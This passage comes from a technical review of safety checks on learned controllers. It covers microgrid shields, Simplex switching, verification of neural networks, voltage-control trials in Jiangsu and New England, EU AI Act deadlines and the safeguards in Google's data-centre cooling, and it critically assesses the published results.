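| | Full shield | Same controller, islanding rule off | Controller trained with a penalty |
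|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall in the reserve (kWh) | 0.00000006 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Mean cost per day | 122.69 | 121.39 | 114.34 |
| Mean computing time (s) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Longest computing time (s) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The shortfall with the full shield is about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance. The penalty alone did not prevent violations, even after training converged. The slowest decision took less than half a percent of the one-minute step on a laptop processor, so the method is fast enough to run within each step.

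The controller with the full shield cost 7.3% more per day than the one trained with a penalty. Switching off its islanding rule lowered its cost by only 1.1%, so most of the difference came from how the two controllers had learned to behave. The paper reports no measure of spread for these averages, so part of the gap may be chance. It also gives no unit for the costs. They can't be euros, because buying the maximum 5 kW and running both batteries at full power all day would cost only about €61 at the stated prices. Euro cents are more plausible.

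Those prices also make the experiment a poor guide to what a reserve costs elsewhere. The household paid 0.30 for each kWh it bought and received 0.06 for each kWh it sold, and the model counted 0.15 in battery wear for every kWh moved in or out. Storing a kWh of solar energy and using it later therefore cost 0.30 in wear and saved at most 0.24. The cheapest plan was to use up the energy already in the batteries and never recharge them. Where prices vary enough for storage to pay, a reserve would block more profitable trades, and its cost could be quite different.

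Eichelbeck and colleagues report a mean correction penalty of 120.96 per day, but not how often the shield corrected an action. If the penalty is a plain sum of distances in kilowatts, it averages 0.084 kW per decision, which could mean many small corrections or a few large ones. Small corrections were probably very common, because a neural network that outputs three separate power levels will almost never make them balance exactly. It would be more useful to know how often the islanding rule changed an action that already balanced.

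The shield is partly independent of the controller because it uses explicit equations for the batteries, while the controller learned from experience without a model of the microgrid. However, both rely on the same charge readings. The household was simulated, and its batteries presumably followed the shield's equations. The perfect record therefore shows that the algorithm works as designed, but it is little evidence of how the algorithm would perform in a real home with ageing batteries. Su and colleagues note that safe reinforcement learning is rarely used on real equipment, and then mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

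### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that the household can survive an hour alone depends on several assumptions:

- Only active power matters. The model contains no voltages, so the shield could accept an action that leaves enough energy but an unacceptable voltage.
- The lines lose no energy.
- Forecast errors stay within known bounds. The experiment guaranteed this by making its forecasts from the measured data plus limited random noise. A real forecast has no such guarantee, and a resident may plug in an electric car.
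- The equipment is adequate for the outage. If the battery in the earlier example could deliver only 1.5 kW, it could not meet a 2 kW deficit at any charge. The safe set would be empty, and the shield would have no safe action to choose.

No real microgrid is as simple as the first two assumptions imply, but Eichelbeck and colleagues argue that a simplified model is good enough if it is an abstraction, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it can't. If no behavior in the model breaks a limit, the real system can't break it either.

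For example, suppose the hourly deficit in the three-hour outage could be anything from 1.5 to 2.2 kWh. The model can assume the worst case, 2.2 kWh every hour, and require a reserve of 6.6 kWh, without having to predict when someone will switch on the oven. If the deficit turns out to be 2 kWh an hour, the battery finishes with 0.6 kWh to spare. With 9 kWh stored, this caution lowers the largest permitted sale from 3 kWh to 2.4 kWh.

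A simplification that leaves out something harmful has the opposite effect. If wires lose 3% of the energy they carry, the battery has to release almost 6.2 kWh to deliver 6 kWh. A reserve of 6 kWh would pass a check based on a lossless model, but the battery would run out before the three hours were over. Ignoring line losses is safe only if the forecast margin is large enough to cover them.

The calculation may also fail to protect against surplus power. It uses the lowest forecast of generation minus demand, which protects against empty batteries. In an unexpectedly sunny hour, an islanded microgrid with full batteries could have more power than it can absorb. A real household could turn down its solar panels, but the model treats their output as uncontrollable.

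### Switching to a simpler controller

Battery charge changes slowly enough for a decision every minute, but voltage can leave its limits within a fraction of a second. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to protect voltage with a Simplex design, a form of the runtime assurance used in aviation. A neural network normally controls the inverter that connects the solar panels to the microgrid. When the network's next action might take the system too close to a limit, a decision module switches control to a simple, widely used droop controller.

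The engineers must prove that the droop controller can keep the system safe from the moment it takes over. They do this with a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and, under the droop controller, can never fall from positive to negative. In the battery example, the charge minus 6 kWh would serve as *h* if the simple controller never discharged the battery while the main grid was available. Su and colleagues describe a training method with a similar name, the barrier function, but class it among methods that encourage safe behaviour without guaranteeing it.

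At each step the decision module predicts *h* one control period ahead and switches if

ĥ − λ ≤ 0

where ĥ is the predicted value under the network's proposed action and λ is the largest possible error in the prediction. The prediction is a Taylor approximation, which extends the present value of *h* using its rate of change, the rate at which that rate is changing, and so on. The module also switches if the state could leave the range in which the error bound holds.

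Suppose *h* is 0.30, each step under the neural network lowers it by 0.20, and λ is 0.05. The module predicts 0.10, subtracts λ to get 0.05, and leaves the network in control. At the next step *h* is 0.10 and the prediction is −0.10, so the droop controller takes over while *h* is still positive. The network gets control back once *h* is high enough that another switch is unlikely for several steps.

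Damare and colleagues tested the design on a detailed microgrid simulator with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds. The solar inverter had to keep its voltage within 3% of 480 volts. To see whether the module switched too early, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps (nine milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the limit, at 130.2 steps.

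With solar as the only source, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller, and the decision module never had to intervene in these runs. The team then searched for inputs designed to make the network fail. From 100,000 starting states for each of three arrangements of the microgrid, they found eight, six and five that led to a voltage violation. None of these 19 led to a violation when the decision module was in place.

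The proof applies to equations that Damare and colleagues wrote by hand, while the tests ran on the more detailed simulator. In the comparison runs, voltages from the equations and the simulator differed by at most 0.21%, well below the 3% limit. A real microgrid might differ more from the equations. The droop controller reads the same current measurements as the neural network.

These tests covered up to three energy sources: solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery that only discharged. The certificate was a polynomial with 41 terms for one source and 92 for three. Evaluating the certificate is quick, but finding a valid one beforehand becomes harder as the system grows.

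When Simplex intervenes, it loses more of the learned controller's performance than projection does, because it discards the whole proposal. But the module only evaluates a formula, while projection solves an optimisation problem each time. A microgrid could use both, with projection protecting the energy reserve each minute and Simplex protecting the voltage between those decisions.

### Proving how a neural network behaves

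Formal verification examines the neural network itself before anyone uses it, whereas projection and Simplex treat the network as a black box and control what reaches the equipment. Verification proves a statement about every input in a region, such as every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of normal. Ordinary testing covers only a sample of those inputs.

Most of the networks in this work consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Take a network with two such units,

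y = max(x − 1, 0) − max(x − 2, 0)

with x anywhere from 0 to 3. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1. If a program bounds them separately, it concludes that y lies between −1 and 2. This is true but too cautious, since y actually lies between 0 and 1. The program can do better by splitting the region at x = 2. Below that point the second unit is off and y is between 0 and 1. Above it both units are on, and y is exactly 1. The difficulty is that each further split can double the number of cases.

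Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) brought this kind of proof to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classify an operating point as safe or unsafe, so they could check a controller's proposals. On a 14-bus grid, the network took 0.00007 seconds on average, compared with 0.22 seconds for the full calculation of outages and stability.

Verification took much longer. On a 162-bus grid, the solver found no answer in 50 minutes for a network with 400 ReLU units. After Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis retrained the network with 80% of its weights set to zero, the solver needed 22 to 30 seconds, and the network still classified more than 99% of test points correctly.

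The solver also found an error that this accuracy figure did not reveal. Starting from zero generation, which is unsafe, it searched for the nearest operating point that the network classified as safe. Distance is the largest change in any one input, as a percentage of that input's range. The nearest point the network classified as safe was 65.2% away, but a separate calculation showed that the nearest truly safe point was 66.2% away. The network therefore classified at least one unsafe point as safe. Engineers can add such misclassified points to the training data. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them for a 9-bus grid, accuracy on the test points rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

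The network made many more mistakes in a harder test on 162 buses, which used the full power-flow equations and uncertain wind and demand. It blocked about 96% of the unsafe points (all but 609 of 13,944), but also more than a quarter of the safe ones (1,112 of 4,260).

Later work turned to neural networks that choose generator outputs. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed the worst possible violation on grids of up to 300 buses. This violation could be ten times as large as the worst that conventional methods found. The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of training inputs, and training on a wider range than the network would meet in service reduced the violations.

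Sampling can also underestimate financial losses. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) bounds how much more a neural network's dispatch could cost than the best one. In the hardest case on a 118-bus grid, a fast search that offers no guarantee found a worst excess cost of about $6,000, while an exact solver found an excess of about $69,000 in just under a minute. These calculations used the DC approximation and did not test safety limits.

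By 2025, researchers could verify neural networks for grids as large as 793 buses using the full power flow equations. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the voltage at every bus from the loads. During training, they penalized the worst violation that a fast bounding method could not rule out. They then verified the trained networks with a slower, more exact method. The table shows how far voltages could go beyond their limits, in units where 1 is the normal voltage.

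| Buses | Ordinary training, worst of 5,000 samples | Ordinary training, proven bound | Training with the penalty, worst of 5,000 samples | Training with the penalty, proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

On the largest grid, the ordinary network did better on the samples, but its proven bound was about 150 times worse. The true worst cases may be milder than these bounds, because the verifier stopped at a five-minute limit on the two larger grids. Even so, a guarantee that voltage will go beyond its limit by no more than 35% of normal voltage is of little use when the permitted range is only a few percent, as in the microgrid tests. Training on the largest grid also took longer with the penalty, at 28 hours instead of 20.

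Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that predict generator settings directly. When they narrowed the range of loads, nearly all of these networks' worst-case violations shrank to almost nothing. An operator might therefore get a useful guarantee for the loads expected in the next hour, even if none is available for the whole year. The networks that predict every voltage still had large bounds over the narrower range.

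A proof about predicted voltages is also weaker evidence about the real grid than it appears. On the 793-bus grid, the voltages predicted by the network with the penalty would supply each load with an amount of power that differs from its demand by about 15% on average. Since consumers take the power they want, the real voltages would differ from the ones in the proof. The proof also assumes a fixed grid layout, so engineers would have to repeat it after a line outage.

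Giraud and colleagues leave for future work limits that connect one time step to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output. The battery reserve is a limit of this kind, since each sale affects how long the microgrid can later run alone. A verified network would therefore still need a safe set to protect the reserve.

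## Learned voltage control in Jiangsu and a test on the New England grid

The microgrid shields protected one simulated household and a few simulated inverters. In November 2019, a research team installed a learned controller for a much larger grid at a working control centre run by the State Grid Corporation of China's subsidiary in Jiangsu province. The controller proposes voltage settings for power plants.

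Each plant has an automatic regulator that holds the voltage at its terminals near a set point. Raising the set point makes the plant supply more reactive power, which also raises the voltage at nearby buses. A setting that helps one bus may push another over its limit, so someone has to coordinate the plants.

### Grid Mind

The Jiangsu software followed an earlier system called Grid Mind. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested Grid Mind only on a simulated 14-bus grid. State Grid sponsored their work at GEIRI North America, a research institute in California. Their agent set the voltages of five generators and had to keep every bus between 0.95 and 1.05 times its normal voltage.

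Each of the five generators had five possible set points, which makes 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019), a set of slides from June 2019, lists only 120 actions, the number of ways to assign five different values to five generators. That agent could therefore never give two generators the same set point. The short list probably made training easier, since Shi and Wang also report that performance fell as the number of actions grew.

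In the final test, on 10,000 new cases with random line outages, the agent usually corrected the voltages with one action. Its score dropped at around case 4,100 because it had tried a random action. Agents do this in training to find better actions, and the designers had left the exploration rate at 0.001. At that rate, a controller that acted every five minutes would try a random action about twice a week.

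Grid Mind displayed its suggested action with the expected result, and a human operator had to verify the action before anyone implemented it. Shi and Wang expected the system to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of grid operation in the long term. They did not explain what would replace the operator's verification by then.

### Six weeks of snapshots

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the Jiangsu prototype. The prototype exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software control rooms use to monitor and run a grid. It produced an action in less than 20 milliseconds. The published results cover the high-voltage network of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. The agent chose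 one set point for each plant. It had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07, keep lines within their limits, and cut transmission losses by at least 0.5%.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020 the team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The agent provided what Diao and colleagues call valid controls for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by 3.64% on average. In 1,019 snapshots at least one voltage was outside its limits. The agent fully corrected the voltages in 1,014 of these and improved them in the other five.

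By these figures, the agent found no valid control for about 43 snapshots, although it failed to correct the voltages in only five. It presumably failed in at least 38 cases where the voltages were already acceptable. In those cases it may have saved too little energy, which would be harmless, or pushed a line or a voltage over its limit. Diao and colleagues do not define "valid", so the number of unsafe proposals could be from a handful to several dozen.

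The snapshots also cover only about 60% of the 12,096 five-minute steps in the six weeks. The training procedure skipped snapshots for which the power-flow calculation found no solution, and such failures are more likely when a grid is under unusual stress or its data are poor. If skipped snapshots account for some of the missing steps, the results leave out conditions in which a check would be especially useful.

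The split between training and test data is another weakness. The team made two additional copies of the data, shuffled everything and set aside 20% for testing. If each snapshot appeared three times, about 96% of the test entries had an identical copy in the training set. Testing on later weeks would have better shown how the agent handles new conditions.

Diao and colleagues describe a "real-time application", but they call their evidence numerical simulations on a real grid and never state that an operator or a program changed a real set point on the agent's advice. They also mention a separate pilot, still under way in 2020, in which software would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone without waiting for a person. The loss reduction was therefore most likely calculated rather than measured. The six weeks show that the software could run beside a live control system and give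 mostly good advice, but they provide no record of field operation.

### The power-flow test

The prototype tested its actions with a full power-flow calculation. *Multi-Objective Real-Time Power Flow Control Method Using Soft Actor-Critic*, a US patent on the system (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2022), places a verification module between the learned controller and the execution of its commands. The user interface shows operators the command and its expected performance. The patent's diagram has no fallback for a rejected command.

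The power-flow program was part of the control centre's energy management system, and the agent had trained on the same program. The test therefore cannot reveal a mistake in the model used for both training and testing.

Even so, the check adds something that the agent's reward did not provide. When a voltage or flow is outside its limits, the reward formula in the 2020 paper subtracts one hundredth of

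(V − 1.07) × (V − 0.97)

for each bus with a voltage violation. A bus at 1.08 gives 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.0011, so the penalty is about 0.00001. If another action would correct that voltage but raise losses by 1%, its reward is −1.5. The formula as printed therefore favours leaving the voltage too high. The agent still corrected nearly every violation, presumably because it could usually find an action that lowered losses too, which earned more than 50. But when the two aims conflict, only a separate test against the voltage limit protects the grid.

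The prototype retrained its agents twice a week and picked the best. A new version can be much worse than the old one, as PLASE's scores showed when a single training setting changed. The power-flow test does not depend on which version is in service, so it can stay the same through every update.

### Copying successful guesses

In a follow-up study, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether the Jiangsu task needed reinforcement learning. They used 10,433 snapshots from January to March 2020 as cases for the agents to correct and kept 1,000 for testing. They noticed that a reinforcement-learning agent learned mostly from the last, successful step of each attempt, so they tried random settings in a simulator, kept about 20,000 that worked and trained a network to copy them.

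| Method | Unsolved test cases out of 1,000 | Average number of actions per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings, up to 1,000 tries | 13 | 11.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, some randomness | 16 | 2.91 |
| Reinforcement learning, always its preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation | 21 | 1 |

Imitation did about as well as the comparable reinforcement-learning agent, with a difference of one case, and took much less training. However, its examples came from blind trial and error graded in a simulator, not from experienced operators. The study suggests that a controller can do without reinforcement learning when a single action can solve the problem and a simulation can show whether it worked. This finding doesn't extend to managing a battery reserve or a series of line switchings, where problems may appear later.

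The most surprising result in the table is that random settings solved more cases than any trained agent, with only about 12 guesses needed on average. At the 50 milliseconds per power flow assumed earlier, 12 guesses would take 0.6 seconds and even 1,000 would take less than a minute. A control room could run the guesses in a simulator and send only the successful one to the grid. For this task, then, the learned agent mainly saves time, because testing random guesses with a power flow also finds settings that work.

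If the check rejected the agent's proposal, the program could also try random guesses before calling the operator. Random search solved at least nine of the 22 cases in which the agent that always took its preferred action failed. Adjusting plant voltages alone probably can't solve some cases. Zhou and colleagues found that these cases formed a distinct group when they plotted the main patterns in the data, so a program might recognise many of them early and pass them directly to the operator.

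### Wrong impedances and lost lines

Grid operators in New England had their own doubts about learned voltage control. They wanted to know whether an agent would tolerate an inaccurate grid model and whether its actions would still be valid after a line outage. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to answer both questions in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Five of the seven authors worked for ISO New England, which runs the region's grid. The study is not fully independent, though, because the first author, Di Shi, had helped design Grid Mind.

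The team used three models: the 14-bus grid, a synthetic 200-bus grid of Illinois and ISO New England's own model. They tested the effect of model errors only on the first two. They trained agents with wrong values for the impedance of the lines, which determines how much the voltage drops along them, then tested the agents on the correct model. The error was either 8% or 20% on one line, or a random amount of up to 20% on every line.

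The agents still corrected voltages, typically with a single action, but those trained on wrong models sometimes caused higher losses. Shi and colleagues conclude that such agents are suitable for managing real grids. The result is encouraging for the controller, but it does not show that a check would work with a wrong model, because the experiment always judged the agents with correct impedances.

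A check needs more precision than a controller does. Suppose the voltage is 1.00 at one end of a line and drops by 0.060, so the far end is at 0.940, below the limit of 0.95. If the check uses an impedance that is 20% too low, it predicts a drop of 0.048 and a voltage of 0.952, and wrongly accepts the action. A controller that aims for the middle of the permitted range can tolerate an error of this size, but a check has to judge voltages close to the limit, where the same error reverses the result. A stricter limit of 0.96 would cover the error in this example, but it would also reject some safe actions.

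ISO New England's full model has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 breakers. The team reduced it to about 1,200 buses by merging those connected only by breakers. While those breakers are closed, merging loses almost nothing because the buses have practically the same voltage. But when a breaker between two sections opens, the merged model still shows a single voltage where there are now two. A check that uses merged buses therefore has to rebuild them from current breaker positions before each test, and it will give misleading results if a position is reported wrongly. To test an action that opens one of the breakers removed by merging, it also has to rebuild the model for that action.

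To test outages, Shi and colleagues disconnected ten heavily loaded lines at random on the Illinois grid. On the New England model, they trained an agent with 20 selected outages, some involving two elements at once. They then tested it on 5,000 scenarios with ten outages not used in training, and the agent corrected every voltage violation with one action.

The 5,000 scenarios contain only ten new outages, so they test varying load more than unfamiliar layouts. If each outage counts as one trial, ten successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). In some of the outage tests, losing the line corrected the voltage before the agent acted, so those cases don't measure its skill. The rewards covered voltages and, in some versions, losses or equipment use, but not overloaded lines. After a real outage, a check would also have to test line flows.

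A voltage check can also accept a needlessly disruptive action. In a test with 17 adjustable transformers on the Illinois grid, the agent at first moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 cases, and every move wears the equipment. Adding a reward for leaving transformers alone reduced the number of moves, but a check of voltages alone would have accepted both versions of the agent.

### Good frequency, overloaded lines

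One study examined how the East China grid, which spans five provincial control areas, responds when a large direct-current link fails. The region loses part of its supply and the frequency falls. The existing control scheme divides the missing power among the five areas in preset proportions, which often overloads the connections between them.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents to replace the power lost when a direct-current link fails, without overloading any connection. They started from operating data for May to August 2021, varied the loads and simulated failures of two such links. The agents had the same settings but different random seeds, and all faced the same 20,000 test cases.

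| Agent | Cases with a frequency problem left | Cases with an overload left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 68 |
| 4 | 0 | 86 |
| 5 | 0 | 16 |

A check of frequency alone would have accepted all of these actions, including the 170 that left an overload. In one of Agent 4's cases, three connections were still overloaded.

Zhou and colleagues' results contradict their claim of "guaranteed satisfaction of system operational constraints". The training method limits only the average number of overloaded lines, so individual cases can still fail. Even Agent 4 was a large improvement over sharing the missing power in proportion to each generator's reserves, which left one to three overloads in each of the 20,000 cases.

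A utility that trained a single agent might have ended up with the equivalent of Agent 4. Zhou and colleagues recommend training several agents, running them at the same time, and combining or validating their decisions before execution. In this test, the approach would have worked very well with a check on line flows, because Agents 1 and 2 had a good answer for every case in which another agent failed. Comparing the agents' answers alone would be a weaker check, since all five learned from the same data. These results come from simulated failures, not real ones.

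### Later projects

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a provincial control centre in East China, where agents propose actions to control voltage and line flow. A power-flow program tests each proposal against the latest state of the grid before anyone implements it. As in Jiangsu, the same commercial software served as the agents' training environment.

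In the largest experiment, the team used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020, two thirds for training and the rest for testing. The agent could adjust 150 generators and had to keep five busy transmission corridors below 90% of their limits. It succeeded in every test case within three rounds of adjustment. A check that required complete success in the first round would have rejected some good plans, the same problem as with Malik's shield.

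The agents worked on top of the automatic voltage and generation controls that the centre already ran. This is sensible because the older controls keep working if the check rejects a proposal, but it makes the agents' contribution harder to judge in live operation, where both sets of controls would act on the same grid. The paper describes its tests as taking place in a live operational environment, but the detailed results again come from recorded snapshots.

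Xinhua Silk Road, a Chinese business news service, reports a pilot in which a reinforcement-learning agent coordinates transmission and local distribution networks with power sources, consumers and storage. Since the pilot began, solar forecast accuracy has reached 97.2%, and the local rate of renewable energy use has risen by about 32% in a year. Neither figure shows how often the agent proposed an unsafe action or what stopped it. Better forecasts and new equipment could also account for part of the increase.

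The team behind the RL2Grid benchmark also included staff from the grid operators RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and Germany's 50Hertz. Marchesini and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing methods still struggled with the hard physical limits of real systems.

### European requirements from 2027

An operator in the European Union will also have to consider the Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The law treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in the supply of electricity. Its preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned check that blocks dangerous actions probably meets this definition, but a controller that only reduces losses may not. A check that only solves power-flow equations may not count as AI.

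The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, document how it works and make it keep automatic logs. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to override or stop it. The grid operator must assign competent people to oversee it. None of these rules requires an independent check on every action. For electricity supply, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. If the provider plans and documents regular retraining in that first assessment, the updates need not trigger a new assessment, which would matter for a controller that changes twice a week.

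These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. The new date for safety components in electricity supply is 2 December 2027. The amendment also sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products, such as machinery, that other European safety laws already cover.

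## Automatic data-centre cooling behind a local safety check

The published results from Jiangsu do not show that a learned controller ever changed a real set point, but one did in Google's data centres. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that a learned system developed by Google and its AI company DeepMind was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres. The equipment carried out the system's decisions after an automatic check, without waiting for a person.

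An earlier version only recommended actions, which operators reviewed and carried out by hand. Google (2016) reported that this version reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%. Operators told the developers that reviewing and carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system no longer relied on their review, so its automatic checks became much more important.

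The 2018 announcement gives few technical details. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar controller more fully. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tried it on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

### One five-minute cycle

A large cooling plant chills water, pumps it around the building to collect heat, and releases the heat outdoors. The learned controller chooses set points, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, and decides how many pumps should run. Simpler controllers then bring the equipment to those settings, much as a regulator holds a power plant's voltage.

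1. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud receives a snapshot of the cooling system. A Google data centre supplies readings from thousands of sensors. The building controller used 50 readings.
2. The program generates possible actions. In the buildings, each action combined 12 settings and had to satisfy 59 fixed constraints. These cut the list from roughly 10 million combinations to 100,000.
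3. Neural networks predict how much energy each action would use and how it would affect temperatures and other readings.
4. The program discards any action that it predicts will break a limit. The buildings had 24 limits of this kind, such as a maximum water temperature of 45°F (about 7°C).
5. The program usually chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after an allowance for uncertainty, and sends it to the site.
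6. The local control system tests the action against its own constraints before the equipment carries it out. In the building trials it could also change the action, which makes it a shield.

Gamble and Gao do not explain what happens when a single action fails the local test. The plant might keep its previous settings or return to ordinary control.

The cloud tests are only partly independent of the controller. Operators set the limits, but the predictions come from the same networks that choose the action. If the networks underestimate the water temperature, the program may choose an unsafe action and then accept it. The local test runs separately and can also stop a command that a fault in the cloud has corrupted. But if it only compares settings with fixed limits, it will miss a combination of permitted settings that overheats a room 20 minutes later.

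Luo and colleagues found that early versions of their networks often ignored the proposed action. The buildings' ordinary controls had rarely changed some settings, so the networks could predict the historical data well from the other readings alone. This fault is particularly serious because such a network predicts the same temperature for every candidate action, and the check then either accepts all 100,000 or rejects them all.

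The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem, so the team ran a different kind of test. They changed one setting at a time, such as switching from two chillers to one, and compared the network's response with what engineers and past data led them to expect. They came to decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by its combined score on these tests. A grid operator could test a learned check the same way, by switching off a line in the input and seeing whether the predicted flows change correctly.

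### Allowing for uncertain predictions

Google's system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. In the building controller, ten networks with the same structure but different starting weights made each prediction. For a reading that must stay at or below a limit *u*, the program kept an action if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α is a safety factor, set to 1.

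If the limit is 45°F, an action with an average prediction of 44.7°F and a standard deviation of 0.2°F passes, because the two add up to 44.9°F. Another action has a lower average, 44.5°F, but fails because its standard deviation of 0.8°F brings the total to 45.3°F.

The standard deviation σ measures how much the networks disagree, not how likely they are to be wrong. All ten learned from the same data, so they can make the same mistake. Even if σ described the error perfectly and errors were normally distributed, an action exactly at the boundary would break the limit 16% of the time. Setting α to 2 would reduce this to about 2% but block more safe actions.

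Uncertainty also affects the final choice. The program normally favours actions for which the networks' predictions are similar, but in 5% of decisions it favours promising actions with less certain outcomes, to learn from the results. That is about 14 experiments a day on a working cooling plant. Each must first satisfy the program's constraints, and the building managers tolerated small violations of the temperature limits. A grid operator could hardly allow similar experiments with line switching.

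### Returning to ordinary control

The buildings already ran their equipment by fixed rules, called the sequence of operations. These rules remained available as a fallback throughout the trials, like the simple controller in a Simplex design. The learned controller could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerated amount or if the program found no permitted action. Trane or the developers could also switch the learned controller off, after which Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

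Google's data centres have a similar arrangement. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- uncertainty estimates;
- the two-layer test, in the cloud and on site;
- continuous monitoring for broken constraints;
- an automatic move to a "neutral state", which they do not define, if the system breaks one;
- a gradual handover, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment;
- constant communication between the cloud and the site, presumably so that the site notices a lost connection;
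- ordinary rules as a backup;
- human override at any time.

Only the first two can stop a bad action before it starts. Most of the others limit the damage afterwards, which helps only if the plant can recover in time.

In the building trials, the learned controller sometimes had no permitted action because constraints conflicted. The facility managers had never had to write their limits so precisely, and dispatch rules present the same difficulty. Some limits were so tight that the ordinary controls broke them too. The team found other faulty constraints by comparing the learned controller's decisions with those of the ordinary controls, which sometimes took sensible actions that the constraints prohibited. A utility could compare its learned controller's decisions with its dispatchers' decisions to find some of the sensible actions its check wrongly rejects.

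The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Switching off a chiller could therefore look acceptable in their predictions even if the building would need it an hour later. The team instead used fixed rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to decide when to switch chillers on or off.

A faulty sensor can mislead both the controller and the safety check. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get a reading of 45°F in the main pipe. This correctly compensated for the error if the chiller's sensor was wrong. But if the main sensor was wrong, the water was too warm, and a check that used that sensor would have accepted it.

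### Energy savings and their baselines

| Site | Saving | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | 12%, rising to about 30% | Performance before AI control | First nine months of direct control |
| University campus | About 9% | Trane's ordinary controls | Three-month trial |
| Commercial building | About 13% | Trane's ordinary controls | Three-month trial |

The building trials give stronger evidence but showed smaller savings. The learned and ordinary controllers ran on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They left out the two hours after each handover so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They had improved the ordinary controls beforehand, so savings might be larger in a typical building.

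Google's figure compares energy used per unit of cooling with past performance, so other improvements made in the meantime may have contributed. Its chart also shows a trailing twelve-month average, so part of the rise may come from older, weaker months dropping out.

In the buildings, the learned controller saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, because the equipment was already close to full capacity and the controller had few choices left. Returning to ordinary control in those conditions therefore gives up a smaller percentage saving than on a mild day.

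Google's operators restricted the learned controller to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the possible savings but do not estimate the loss. The savings of 40% reported in 2016 and 30% reported in 2018 may use different baselines and sites, so the gap between them does not measure it. Google could have estimated the loss by running the controller on the same sensor snapshots with narrow and wide limits and comparing the predicted energy use. The estimate would be least reliable for settings that the plant had rarely used.

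### No published rejection rates

Neither publication reports how many actions the checks rejected, how often control returned to the ordinary rules or how many unsafe actions the checks missed. One data centre makes a decision every five minutes, or about 78,000 in nine months, so its logs could have provided good estimates of the first two.

Luo and colleagues report how often each temperature or other reading stayed within its limit during one trial. The learned controller met the limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controls did. This is encouraging for the whole system, but it does not show how much the checks contributed, because a good controller with a useless check could produce the same result.

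It is also unclear how widely Google used the system in 2025 and 2026. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes deployment across Google's global data centres, but it repeats the savings figure from 2016, and the 2018 announcement claimed only "multiple" sites. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Google employees, discusses data-centre efficiency and cooling but does not mention learned cooling control. Google may still use it without advertising it. The 2018 results may also not apply to Google's latest computing systems, which are all liquid-cooled, according to a Google vice president in Network World's *Q&A*.

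### Why a grid is harder to protect

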